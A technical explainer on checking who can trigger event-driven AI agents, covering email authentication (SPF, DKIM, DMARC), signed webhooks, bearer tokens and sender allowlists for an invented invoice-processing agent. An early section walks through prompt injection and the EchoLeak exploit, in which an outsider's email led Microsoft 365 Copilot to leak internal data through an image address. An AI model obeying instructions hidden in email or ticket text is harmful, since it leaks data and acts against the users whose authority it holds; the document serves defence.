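# Authenticating who may trigger an AI agent: sender checks, signed webhooks and allowlists

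## How an outside event starts an agent, and what checking its origin can show

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can send a message or change a record as well as answer a question. Most people use agents by typing requests in a chat window. An event-triggered agent instead starts work when an outside event arrives, without a user asking at that moment. This event is called the trigger, and it might be an email or a new support ticket. Because no user is present to question who sent it, software has to check the sender. An origin check is any test of where a trigger came from that runs before the model reads its content.

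Agents that outside events can start are ordinary commercial products. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, a manual page for its agent-building tool Copilot Studio, lists new files, completed tasks and the passage of time as triggers, and a Microsoft training course adds new email. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a saved task start on a schedule, on a call from another program, or on activity in a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes starting an agent from a support tool. Robb (2025), in *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?*, cites a Microsoft count of almost 250,000 organisations using Copilot Studio agents, but that figure covers agents of every kind and doesn't show how many start on events.

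### From event to action

The example from here on is an invented company with 200 approved supplier accounts. Its agent reads the invoice mailbox, which receives 4,000 messages a month. The agent also starts when the support desk sends it a webhook, an HTTP request that one service sends to another to report an event. The agent can read the ledger, reply to messages and schedule payments.

A company's mail server can accept an invoice emailed by a supplier even if the two firms have never been in touch. Crocker writes that internet mail is designed to let users and servers exchange messages without prior, direct arrangement between their organisations. Anyone who knows the address can therefore produce an event by emailing it.

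A receiver then picks up the event. In Copilot Studio this is a connector, which delivers the event's details to the agent as a payload of plain text or structured data. The receiver is conventional code with fixed rules, and it can discard the event before any of it reaches the model. An origin check belongs in the receiver because, once the text has gone through, the model has already received any instructions in it.

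Next, the text enters the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to determine what to do. Microsoft delivers the payload as a message, and the agent follows both its maker's standing instructions and any instructions in the payload. The maker is supposed to write the payload's instructions too, but the payload also carries the content of the event. The default payload for one database trigger is the line "Use content from Body", and in an invoice mailbox, an outsider writes the body.

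Once triggered, a Copilot Studio agent can choose only among actions that its maker defined beforehand, which limits the damage it can do. An Anthropic scheduled task can do more, because it is a full coding session that runs shell commands and can use any outside service its owner has left connected. Both act with somebody else's authority. Microsoft's event triggers run only on the maker's credentials, and whatever an Anthropic task does through its owner's accounts appears under the owner's name. Microsoft also tells makers that, for an agent to run unattended, every action needs a login that requires no user input. Once published, the agent reacts automatically each time a trigger fires, according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*. For the invoice agent, that means roughly 130 runs a day from email alone.

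Neely (2026), in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*, proposes asking two questions before any such agent goes live: what can reach it, and whose authority does it act with? Anyone with an email account can reach the invoice agent as it stands, and it acts with the finance department's authority. That combination is bad even if the agent never makes an honest mistake.

### Prompt injection, zero-click attacks and EchoLeak

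The reason is prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that gets it to follow an attacker's instructions. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace the problem to how a language model takes in its prompt. The developer's rules, the user's request and any documents all reach the model as natural language, and it treats all of it as potential instructions. Databases face a similar attack, but there engineers can keep commands apart from data by enforcing a strict format, which isn't possible with free-form language. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the hostile text comes inside a document or an email instead of from the person typing, and this is the form that matters for an agent with nobody typing.

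A human reader may not see the text. An email usually contains a formatted version and a plain one, and Robb quotes Daniel Rapp of the email security company Proofpoint on recent attacks in which the two were completely different. The plain version can contain instructions for a machine while a person reading the formatted version sees nothing wrong.

A zero-click attack succeeds without the victim clicking, opening or approving anything. The term comes from older work on phone spyware. The best-known AI case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers employees' questions by drawing on their mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions that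 seemed meant for the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions, placing sensitive data from its context in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the outsider's server.

Aim Labs demonstrated this as a proof of concept and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were victims.

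The EchoLeak email did not trigger Copilot, though. It sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot something, and Reddy and Gujral's threat model assumes the victim does so at least occasionally. The attacker also needed that question to make Copilot retrieve that particular email, and Ravia devotes much of the article to making this more likely. An event-triggered agent removes both obstacles, because the email's arrival starts the run and the agent has instructions to read that email. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that injected text could take data out of a widely used product, but only indirect evidence about event-triggered agents. Still, removing the attacker's two main uncertainties is unlikely to make the attack harder.

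An origin check by itself probably would not have stopped the attack. The attack could come from any sender address, so the attacker could have registered a domain, set it up properly and passed every test of whether the mail really came from there. Copilot's fault was in a later step, where it let an outsider's email direct what happened to internal data. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more powerful program to reach files it could not open itself. Knowing that a message is from outside helps only if the system then treats it differently.

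In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison describes the case as an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The invoice agent has all three through its ledger, its mailbox and its ability to reply. It can also pay people, which Copilot could not do in this attack.

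### Three identities behind one event

The question "Who sent this?" can refer to the delivering service, the acting account or the content author, and much of the confusion about origin checks comes from identifying one of them and treating the answer as if it identified another. The delivering service is the system that hands the event to the agent, such as a mail server or a ticketing platform. The acting account is the account whose action caused the event. The content author is whoever wrote the text the agent reads. When someone writes a request and submits it from their own account, there is no need to distinguish the acting account from the content author.

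Suppose a stranger writes a note asking that a supplier's future payments go to a new bank account, and sends it to a clerk at the supplier. The clerk thinks it came from head office and forwards it to the invented company's support desk. Priya, who works there, opens a ticket on the supplier's behalf and pastes the note in. The desk's software then sends the agent a webhook. The delivering service is the ticketing platform, the acting account is Priya's, and the content author is the stranger, whose name appears nowhere. The supplier's name appears in the field for the party that wants help, and the agent's maker could easily mistake that field for the source of the request.

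Real ticketing software can make this worse. In Zendesk, the requester is the person asking for support and the submitter is the user who creates the ticket. If a member of staff opens a ticket for a customer, the staff member becomes both the submitter and the author of the first comment. On such a platform, Priya would be the official author of the stranger's note. As an exception, when staff recover a suspended ticket, whoever recovers it becomes the submitter, but the first comment may still show the original sender. A program that creates a ticket can also name a comment author other than the account it logs in with. And as Zendesk's *Tickets vs Requests APIs* explains, an anonymous user can submit a support request without logging in and supply a name with the text, so a ticket's author field records what somebody told the platform.

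Email has the same split. *Email Author Header Field*, a specification from the internet standards body IETF, explains that the From line was meant to name the author of a message's content, with a separate Sender line for whoever first handled it on the author's behalf. After strict protections were placed on the use of the From line, mailing lists began rewriting it so that receiving servers would not reject their mail, and it came to identify mainly who handled the message. The specification adds an Author line to preserve the original meaning.

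Common checks differ in how much they show about an event's origin. For email, the standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC together test whether the domain in the visible From address authorised the message. A pass identifies an organisation's domain but not the person who wrote the message. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) explicitly separates the signer's identity from that of the purported author. The signature protects the text it covers against changes in transit, but kilabit.info's *RFC 5863 DKIM DEVOPS*, which summarises the standard's operating guide, distinguishes the integrity of content from its validity, so a fraudulent invoice can still arrive unaltered.

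A signed webhook carries a cryptographic code which shows that the message came from a holder of the key and that nobody altered it. This authenticates the service that delivered the message. The account that triggered the event is named in a field of the message, and the receiver can rely on that field about as far as it trusts the service to identify its users correctly. GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* explains that most events name the user who triggered them in a "sender" field, but warns developers not to assume that the field always identifies the person responsible. When GitHub cannot resolve a user, it fills in a placeholder account named "ghost". A rule that treated "ghost" as an ordinary user would admit events with no known person behind them.

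Some triggers rely on a bearer token, a secret string that works for whoever has it. Anthropic's scheduled tasks use one for calls from other programs. Because anyone with the token can send text, the company's documentation says the text reaches Claude inside a block that labels it untrusted and tells Claude not to follow instructions in it unless the owner's saved prompt provides for that. The label is only text, so its value depends on the model heeding it. Claude does treat the saved prompt as its assignment, but the trigger shows only that an authorised session stored the prompt earlier, and the prompt cannot count as consent to particular actions during the run.

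| Check | Delivering service | Acting account | Content author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email domain checks | Not tested: the company's own mail server hands the message over | The domain in the From address, but not the person | No |
| Webhook signature | Yes, as a holder of the key | Only as the service reports it | No |
| Bearer token | Only that the caller holds the token | No | No |
| Matching the reported account to a list | No | Yes, if the report is right and the owner still controls the account | No |

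No check in the table can establish who composed the words (the last column), because people paste, forward and quote text. If Priya's ticket had passed every check that applies to it, the agent's maker would know that the support desk sent the event and that Priya's account opened the ticket. Those facts are useful, but they don't show that the bank details are genuine.

### The order of the tasks

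For the invoice agent, the first step is to verify the email, because a sender can type any supplier's name in the From line. The support desk's webhooks need a separate check that each one is genuine and that nobody is resending an old one. The company can then identify the account by matching the sender to one of the 200 suppliers or to a member of staff. This has to come after verification because a match against a forged name is worthless. Next, the company can decide what that account may start. A known supplier's invoice might justify checking the ledger and replying, while a change of bank details might need a person. Finally, the company has to test the remaining risk with messages that pass every check but still carry a stranger's instructions, as Priya's ticket does.

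## Checking that an email comes from the domain it names

Every email has two sender addresses, and they don't have to match. The sending server gives the first, called the envelope sender, in the MAIL FROM command, and failure notices go back to that address. The second is in the message's From line, which mail programs show to the reader. Whoever runs the sending server can put any address in either place. The receiving server can't simply refuse mail in which the two differ, because honest suppliers often hire a billing service that sends their invoices and collects the failure notices at its own address.

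SPF tests the domain of the envelope sender, and DKIM tests whichever domain signed the message. Neither domain has to match the one in the From line, so DMARC connects the SPF and DKIM results to that domain. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current version, which the IETF published in May 2026 as RFC 9989. All three standards rely on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory, where domain owners can publish short text records.

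### One supplier invoice, checked three times

Suppose that one of the 200 suppliers is Norley Paper, which owns norley.example. The company with the invoice agent owns buyer.example, and its mail server is mx.buyer.example. Norley has published these records (the key is shortened):

```
bounce.norley.example           TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all"
inv1._domainkey.norley.example  TXT  "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBg..."
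_dmarc.norley.example           TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@norley.example"
```

A server at the address 192.0.2.10 connects to mx.buyer.example and delivers an invoice. The first line below is the envelope command, and the rest are headers of the message:

```
MAIL FROM:<invoices@bounce.norley.example>

DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=norley.example; s=inv1;
    h=from:to:subject:date; bh=...; b=...
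From: Norley Paper <accounts@norley.example>
To: invoices@buyer.example
Subject: Invoice 4471
```

To check SPF, mx.buyer.example fetches the SPF record for the envelope sender's domain, bounce.norley.example. The record authorises one server, 192.0.2.10, and its ending, `-all`, marks every other server as unauthorised. The connection came from 192.0.2.10, so SPF passes for bounce.norley.example. The pass is informative because the record is narrow. Herr and Levine warn that many domain owners have published extremely broad records, which authorise large ranges of addresses.

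For DKIM, the server reads two tags in the signature: `d`, the signing domain, and `s`, which identifies one of that domain's keys. These tell it where to find the public key, in this case at inv1._domainkey.norley.example. The server uses the key to check that the body and the headers listed in the `h` tag are the ones Norley signed. They match, so DKIM passes for norley.example. A signature doesn't have to cover the Subject line. If `h` doesn't list it, Kucherawy (2019) notes in *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status*, somebody could change the subject after signing without invalidating the signature, and a mail server may decide to refuse such signatures.

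For DMARC, the server takes the domain in the From line, norley.example, and finds a record at _dmarc.norley.example. It then compares the From domain with each domain that SPF or DKIM has verified. Under relaxed alignment, the default, two domains match if they share an organisational domain, meaning the highest domain under the same administration. Under strict alignment, they must be identical. The DKIM domain is identical to norley.example and the SPF domain is a subdomain of it, so this invoice has two aligned passes, of which DMARC requires only one.

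The server records all this in a header of its own:

```
Authentication-Results: mx.buyer.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=bounce.norley.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=norley.example header.s=inv1;
    dmarc=pass header.from=norley.example
```

Now an attacker copies the invoice, changes the bank details and sends it from a server of their own. The From line still reads accounts@norley.example. The attacker owns quickpost.example, has published a correct SPF record for it, uses it in the envelope and signs the message with its key. The results are:

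```
Authentication-Results: mx.buyer.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=quickpost.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=quickpost.example header.s=k1;
    dmarc=fail header.from=norley.example
```

SPF and DKIM both correctly pass, because the owner of quickpost.example authorised the server and signed the message. Code that looked only for `spf=pass` and `dkim=pass` would accept the forgery. DMARC fails because neither verified domain matches the one in the From line.

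Herr and Levine stress that a DMARC pass doesn't validate the part of the address before the @ sign, because it identifies only a domain. If the company's list of suppliers includes accounts@norley.example, the company depends on Norley's mail system to stop other Norley employees from using that address. Relaxed alignment also extends trust to every subdomain. Someone who gained control of the DNS records for old-site.norley.example could publish an SPF record there, send mail with norley.example in the From line, and get an aligned pass. Strict alignment would prevent this, but Norley would then have to rely on DKIM for its invoices, because their envelope domain is a subdomain.

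### How RFC 9989 finds the policy

Checking alignment depends on working out which domain names belong to the same organisation. The names bounce.norley.example and norley.example both belong to Norley, whereas two names ending in .co.uk usually belong to unrelated firms. RFC 7489, the 2015 version of DMARC, suggested that mail servers consult a public list of shared endings like .co.uk. It didn't specify which list to use or how often to refresh it, so two servers could reach different answers about the same message. RFC 9989 replaces the list with a series of DNS queries known as the tree walk.

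If the From line named billing.eu.norley.example, the server would look for a DMARC record at each of these names:

```
_dmarc.billing.eu.norley.example
_dmarc.eu.norley.example
_dmarc.norley.example
_dmarc.example
```

Only the third has a record, so norley.example is the organisational domain and its policy applies. When several names have records, the shortest is normally the organisational domain, but if the exact From domain has a record, that record's policy applies. The receiving server makes at most eight queries, because otherwise an attacker could send mail from names with hundreds of parts and make it look up every level. For a name with more than eight parts, the server checks the full name first and then skips to the last seven parts.

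RFC 9989 also changes the tags an owner can put in the record. The new `psd` tag marks a name as a shared ending, like .co.uk, or as the top of one organisation, and either value ends the walk. The `np` tag sets a policy for subdomains that don't exist. Norley could use it to ask receivers to reject mail from an invented payments.norley.example while it was still sorting out its real subdomains. The `t` tag marks a policy as under test and lowers it by one level, so reject becomes quarantine and quarantine becomes none.

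The `t` tag replaces `pct`, which was meant to apply a policy to a chosen percentage of failing mail. Herr and Levine report that mail servers usually applied `pct` inaccurately unless its value was 0 or 100. The `rf` and `ri` tags, which covered the format and timing of reports, are also gone.

Servers that still follow the 2015 rules may identify a different organisational domain from servers that use the tree walk. A domain owner can avoid this problem by publishing a record for every domain it uses in From lines and requiring strict alignment. The company that runs the invoice agent can't make its suppliers do this, but it can find out which rules its own mail server follows.

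### Forwarding and mailing lists

Genuine mail can fail these checks too. Suppose the company bought a competitor whose old address forwards all mail to the invoice mailbox. When Norley sends an invoice to the old address, the forwarding server makes the final connection to mx.buyer.example. That server isn't in Norley's SPF record, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature generally stays valid because a plain forwarder doesn't alter the text, so the invoice still passes DMARC. For this reason, Herr and Levine require domain owners with a reject policy to sign their mail and not rely on SPF alone.

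Norley's `-all` could cause mail to be rejected here despite its valid signature. A mail server can check SPF before it receives any of the message, and some servers refuse the connection at that point if SPF fails. The server then never receives the signature, and Norley gets no DMARC report of the rejection.

Mailing lists interfere more with these checks. List software often adds a footer to the body or a label to the subject, and either change invalidates a signature that covers that text. The list also sends from its own servers, so SPF can pass only for the list's domain. Neither check then passes for the domain in the original From line, so DMARC fails. Lists rewrite the From line to avoid this. A message from accounts@norley.example might arrive as accounts=norley.example@lists.trade.example, which passes DMARC for the list's domain. The agent's code should treat this as mail from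 trade.example. If it instead decoded the supplier's address from the part before the @, anyone with a domain could write a supplier's name there and be accepted as that supplier.

The IETF tried to solve the problem with the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which it published as an experiment in 2019. Under ARC, each server that handles a message records the authentication results it saw and signs that record, so the final server can see whether the message passed its checks before forwarding broke them. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, explain why it failed. A valid chain shows who signed it, but the final server still has to decide whether to trust each signer, and nobody built a reputation system for signers that worked across the internet. ARC also shows which server changed a message, but not what it changed. An attacker could route mail through a careless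 forwarder and benefit from the forwarder's good reputation.

Adams and Levine want the IETF to retire ARC, and tell operators not to base delivery decisions on it unless they have solid reputation data. By February, Seth Blank, one of the editors of the ARC specification, had become more comfortable with retiring it before a successor was ready, according to a message quoted in Brotman's *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment* (2026). Suped's company blog post *ARC is being retired* reports that a revised draft of the proposal appeared on 21 October 2026 and that the IETF has not yet approved it.

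The intended successor is DKIM2. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) proposes that every server that forwards a message add a signature covering the envelope addresses it used. A server that alters the text would also add a "recipe" for undoing the alteration, so that the final server could rebuild the original and check the first signature. If a supplier such as Norley sent a message through a mailing list, the company could then separate what the supplier wrote from what the list added. The final server would still have to judge whether the list's additions were harmless. DKIM2 was a working draft as of 1 November 2026, and the invoice agent can't depend on suppliers using it.

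### Mail that fails can still reach the agent

Because so much legitimate mail fails this check, section 7.4 of RFC 9989 forbids mail servers from rejecting a message solely because the domain's owner has published `p=reject`. The server must also consider other knowledge, such as how the domain's genuine mail usually arrives. If it has none, it must treat the message as though the policy were quarantine, which in practice usually means delivering it to the spam folder. The RFC isn't quite consistent about this, since section 5.4 uses "SHOULD NOT", which in IETF documents allows exceptions, while section 7.4 and the list of conformance requirements use "MUST NOT".

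Many mail servers ignore the rule anyway. Herr and Levine admit that few servers treat forwarded mail differently, that servers often reject list mail because of a `p=reject` policy, and that new advice is unlikely to change this. The company therefore has to find out what its own server does, because a supplier's strict policy doesn't guarantee that the server will block mail forged in the supplier's name.

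A forged invoice in the spam folder is fairly harmless to a human clerk, who seldom opens that folder. It is more dangerous if the agent is connected to every folder in the mailbox. If Norley's policy were `p=none`, DMARC would not keep the forgery out of the inbox, because mail servers must not handle a message differently on account of that policy, though another filter might still catch it.

The agent can follow a stricter rule than the mail server. Section 7.4 exists because rejection loses legitimate mail and can cause list software to unsubscribe people whose servers keep refusing its messages. Declining to start the agent causes neither problem, because the message stays in the mailbox, where a person can read it, and the sender's server sees a normal delivery. So there is little reason to let any message that fails DMARC start an agent that can schedule payments, whatever policy the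 supplier has published.

### Getting the result to the agent's code

The code that decides whether to start the agent can read the server's findings from the Authentication-Results header. The first item in the header is an identifier for the service that did the checking, which in this example is mx.buyer.example. But the header is ordinary text, and an attacker can write one before sending the message:

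```
Authentication-Results: mx.buyer.example;
    dmarc=pass header.from=norley.example
```

Kucherawy's specification therefore requires a mail server to delete any incoming Authentication-Results header that bears the server's own identifier, unless the message came directly from another trusted server. Deleting all incoming Authentication-Results headers is simpler and safer, but it can break a DKIM signature that covers one of them and can discard results from an outside service that the company trusts. Administrators can test the deletion by sending a message with a forged header from an outside account and checking what arrives. Kucherawy advises that software ignore these headers until someone has confirmed that the mail server removes forgeries.

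With a compliant server, the agent's receiver can process each message in this order:

1. Read only the headers of the message itself. An attached email may have its own Authentication-Results header, which is either old or forged.
2. Discard every Authentication-Results header whose identifier isn't exactly mx.buyer.example.
3. Look for a DMARC result in what remains. A server may write one header for each test, so several headers are normal, but two different DMARC results are not.
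4. Take the domain from `header.from` and compare it with the list of suppliers. Ignore the display name, since a sender can put "Norley Paper" in front of any address.
5. Pass the body to the model only if these steps succeed.

The code also has to handle a From line that contains addresses at more than one domain. DMARC doesn't cover such messages, and attackers have used them to avoid the check while a mail program displays the forged domain. Most of these messages are abusive, so the receiver can hold them all.

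Ordinary code, not the model, should check the sender's domain. Code can compare an identifier with a fixed string exactly and get the same result every time, while a forged header and a real one look similar to a model. An attacker could also influence the model's decision with a note in the email body, supposedly from "IT", that a DMARC failure is expected this week. If the agent's instructions need to mention the sender, the receiver can supply the verified domain as a separate field and leave out the raw headers.

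Some mail services handle the header checks themselves. AgentMail, which provides mailboxes for AI agents, checks SPF, DKIM and DMARC before delivery. According to AgentMail's *Why are my emails not showing up?*, it drops mail that explicitly fails and labels mail as unauthenticated if there are no SPF or DKIM results. Unauthenticated mail triggers a separate event, `message.received.unauthenticated`, so a maker can connect the agent to the ordinary event and send the other one to a person. On a conventional mail server, the maker has to write code to separate the two kinds of mail.

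AgentMail's rules differ from DMARC's, however. It drops a message if either SPF or DKIM fails, and it ignores a DMARC failure if the domain's policy is "none". The table shows how AgentMail's published conditions apply to the Norley examples.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC | AgentMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice sent directly | Pass | Pass | Pass | Delivers it |
| Invoice forwarded with its signature intact | Fail | Pass | Pass | Drops it |
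| Forgery, Norley's policy is reject | Pass for quickpost.example | Pass for quickpost.example | Fail | Drops it |
| Forgery, Norley's policy is none | Pass for quickpost.example | Pass for quickpost.example | Fail | Delivers it as authenticated |

The last row is the serious case, because an attacker who sets up their own domain properly can forge email from a supplier with no enforcing policy, and the message will meet every condition for ordinary delivery. A developer who took "authenticated" to mean that the From address was genuine would be wrong about that message. The receiver should still look for an aligned pass wherever the service provides the separate results.

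The case in the second row also costs money, because a genuine invoice can disappear without either firm noticing until the payment is late. AgentMail sends no failure notice when it drops a message, and the supplier's server may record a successful delivery.

### What to do with each result

The invoice agent's receiver needs a rule for every result that the mail server can report, including the absence of one.

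| DMARC result | Meaning | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| `pass` | At least one aligned pass | Compares the sender with the supplier list, then decides whether to start the agent |
| `fail` | The domain has a DMARC record, but the message has no aligned pass | Leaves the message for a person, whatever the policy |
| `none` | The domain has no DMARC record | Continues only if DKIM passed and `header.d` is identical to the From domain; otherwise leaves it for a person |
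| `temperror` | A temporary fault, such as an unreachable DNS server | Holds the message until the checks run again |
| `permerror` | A lasting fault, such as a malformed record | Leaves it for a person, who can tell the supplier |
| No result, or two that conflict | The server did not check, or a forged header got through | Holds the message and alerts the mail administrator |

The rule for `none` keeps the agent useful for suppliers who sign their mail but have never published a DMARC record. A valid DKIM signature from the domain in the From address would have produced an aligned pass if the record existed. Kucherawy gives a similar example of a local policy, which accepts only signatures from the domain in the From line. An SPF pass could in principle serve the same purpose, but many SPF records are too broad, so DKIM is the better choice for an agent that handles payments.

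The operator has to decide in advance how to handle temporary errors. Herr and Levine allow either delivering the message anyway or returning a temporary refusal, after which the sending server tries again later. Delivery makes sense for human readers, who would rather have their mail, but refusal is better for the invoice agent. A retry usually does little harm, and somebody able to block DNS replies could otherwise cause the error on purpose to get a forgery through. The mail server has to issue the refusal before it accepts the message. Once the message is accepted, the `temperror` stays in the header, and the receiver can only ask for a fresh check. The DKIM check is easy to repeat from the stored message as long as the key is still in the DNS, but repeating the SPF check also requires the address of the server that made the original connection.

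Genuine mail can still fail the check after passing through a forwarder or mailing list. If the company knows the forwarder, as it does for the old address of the competitor it bought, it can configure mx.buyer.example to accept that server's authentication results. Kucherawy's specification allows this, and the forwarding server can sign its results so that nobody else can fake them. For other messages that fail, a person can ask the supplier to write to the invoice mailbox directly. At an invented failure rate of one message in fifty, somebody would have to review 80 messages a month, or about four each working day.

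The company should not accept an email that fails DMARC just because the From line names a known supplier. Norley's invoice, once a mailing list has altered it, and the attacker's forgery both arrive with `dmarc=fail header.from=norley.example`, so the receiver cannot use the DMARC result to tell them apart.

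## How many senders can be verified and how much mail is spoofed

Requiring an aligned pass from every sender is practical only if most genuine suppliers can produce one. To help estimate how many can, researchers scan DNS records and count domains, so a neglected website counts as much as a bank. Mail services count messages instead, so the domains that send the most mail dominate the result. The two counts can look contradictory. In 2026, one scan found a DMARC record at 30% of domains, while 89% of the messages that one security company processed passed DMARC.

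### Counting domains

Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, scanned 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. They took the domains from Tranco, a website ranking that many researchers use, and left out technical ones that most people would not recognise as a sender. On 1 April, 55.0% of the domains had a valid DMARC record, but 51.2% of those records gave recipients no protection. They counted a record as giving no protection if its policy was none, or if its main policy was reject but its subdomain policy was none, which leaves invented subdomains open to forgery.

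The strictest category in the study by Länge and colleagues requires a reject policy that covers every failing message from the domain and its subdomains, plus an address for reports. Its share of the 100,000 domains rose from 13.1% to 14.8% in eight months. Counting every domain with a reject policy would have made the April share 16.1%. Reports help the domain's owner more than the recipient, so the more useful figure for a company that receives invoices is the 25.8% of domains with a policy to quarantine or reject all failing mail.

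Larger scans reach less popular domains. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found 458,467 DMARC records among Tranco's top million domains on 18 July 2026. Of those, 46.9% had an enforcing policy (quarantine or reject) that applied to all mail. Berezin runs the scan for a marketing company. The other large scans come from companies that sell help with DMARC and benefit if the gaps look alarming. EasyDMARC (2026) examined the 1.8 million most visited domains, and DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers all 5.5 million domains on the Tranco list. Azad (2026), writing for DMARCguard, compares these with a scan of 73.3 million domains by another vendor, Red Sift.

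| Scan | Domains | Date | Have a DMARC record | Have an enforcing policy | Share of records that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues | 100,000 | April 2025 | 55.0% | 25.8% | 47% |
| Berezin | 1 million | July 2026 | 45.8% | 21.5% | 47% |
| EasyDMARC | 1.8 million | Early 2026 | 52.1% | 22.9% | 44% |
| DMARCguard | 5.5 million | February 2026 | 30.4% | 12.8% | 42% |
| Red Sift | 73.3 million | December 2025 | 14.9% | 2.5% (reject only) | 17% (reject only) |

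Popularity explains much of the spread. In DMARCguard's data, 62.5% of the top 10,000 domains have a DMARC record, about twice the share for the whole list. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), an academic scan of some 12 million domains, also found that the top million use SPF and DMARC more often than the rest. But popularity can't explain all of it, because EasyDMARC's 1.8 million domains have a higher share of records than Berezin's one million. The two scans use different rankings, and only about 659,000 of Berezin's domains have a server listed for incoming mail. Roughly a third may therefore not use email, which gives their owners less reason to think about DMARC.

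The last column varies much less than the others, apart from Red Sift's figure, which leaves out quarantine. Owners of obscure domains seldom publish a record, but those who do are nearly as likely to enforce it as owners of popular domains. The definitions also differ slightly, since Länge and colleagues required protection for subdomains as well, whereas DMARCguard did not examine subdomain policies. A vendor's customers can raise the totals further. Valimail (2026), which sells email authentication, reports records at 78% of the domains it tracks and enforcement at 42%.

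Figures for DKIM are less reliable than those for DMARC. A DMARC record is always at a predictable name, but a DKIM key is stored under a selector that the owner chooses, and DNS provides no list of selectors. DMARCguard tried six common ones, such as "google" and "selector1", and found keys at 22.7% of domains. It estimates that the true share may be five to ten percentage points higher. The scan would have missed Norley's key, which is stored under "inv1". SPF alone doesn't survive forwarding, and DMARCguard reports that 43.0% of domains with a DMARC record have SPF but no DKIM. That figure must be too high, because the scan misses keys stored under other selectors.

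All these lists rank websites, while the invoice agent deals with suppliers. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) gives a closer comparison, with March 2026 measurements of 129 organisations. Of these, 29% had no DMARC and another 31% had a DMARC policy of none, so 60% had no enforcing policy. SPF was absent at 12%. At the same rates, about 120 of the company's 200 suppliers would have no enforcing DMARC policy, though the sample is small and covers one industry in one country.

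Domain owners are supposed to start with a policy of none while they find all the services that send mail for them, and then tighten it. Azad quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that most organisations report being able to move on after six to eight weeks. In the daily scans, 19,625 domains had a record in April 2025 that collected reports but gave no protection. By December, only 2,225 of these (11%) had moved to consistent quarantine or rejection with reports. Caution is understandable, because owners who tighten the policy too early can block their own mail. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017), which includes a user study, found that the fragility of DKIM signatures discouraged administrators from deploying DMARC.

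### Counting messages

TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) collects figures on email messages from Radar, the public statistics site of Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and sells email security. The table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025.

| Result | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed DMARC | 87.46% | 89.26% |
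| Failed DMARC | 6.00% | 5.48% |
| Sender's domain had no DMARC record | 6.54% | 5.26% |
| Failed SPF | 17.69% | 15.78% |
| Passed DKIM | 88.39% | 90.28% |

Cloudflare draws these figures from mail it processes for its email security customers, so they are a fair guide to what a company that pays for filtering receives, but not to all mail. The pass rate is far higher than the share of domains with a record because large senders, such as newsletter services and online shops, send so many of the messages and usually authenticate them, while a small supplier that sends twenty invoices a month hardly affects the average.

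Cloudflare has also published numbers that appear to contradict this. In its annual threat report, Cloudflare (2026) found that of 450 million emails it screened, nearly 43% failed SPF, more than 44% lacked a valid DKIM signature and 46% failed DMARC. The report doesn't explain the difference. The 450 million may have been mainly messages that Cloudflare's filters had already flagged. When Cloudflare launched the email section of Radar, it was processing tens of millions of messages a day, so 450 million would be only a few weeks of ordinary traffic. If the sample was mainly flagged mail, the 46% is a poor guide to the failure rate in a normal mailbox, and more than half of the suspicious mail did not fail DMARC.

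### How much malicious mail forges a domain, and how much passes

Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) gives the most direct count of forged domains. Microsoft detected about 7.3 billion phishing emails from July to September 2026. It also found about 129 million malicious messages that used the real domain of a business service it was tracking, most often the document-signing company DocuSign. The monthly number of these messages had been between 41 and 46 million since at least May. If all 129 million are part of the larger total, they make up 1.8% of it.

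That percentage is a minimum for exact-domain forgery, since Microsoft counted only the services it tracked. A forged invoice from a firm like Norley would not be included. Microsoft sells the filters that made these detections, so it has a reason to stress the threat, but it also reports that many of the messages reached their recipients even though they had failed authentication and the filters had identified them as malicious. In those cases, an organisation or a user had set up an exception that overrode the protection. An agent connected to such a mailbox would receive the forgery, so its receiver still has to check the DMARC result itself.

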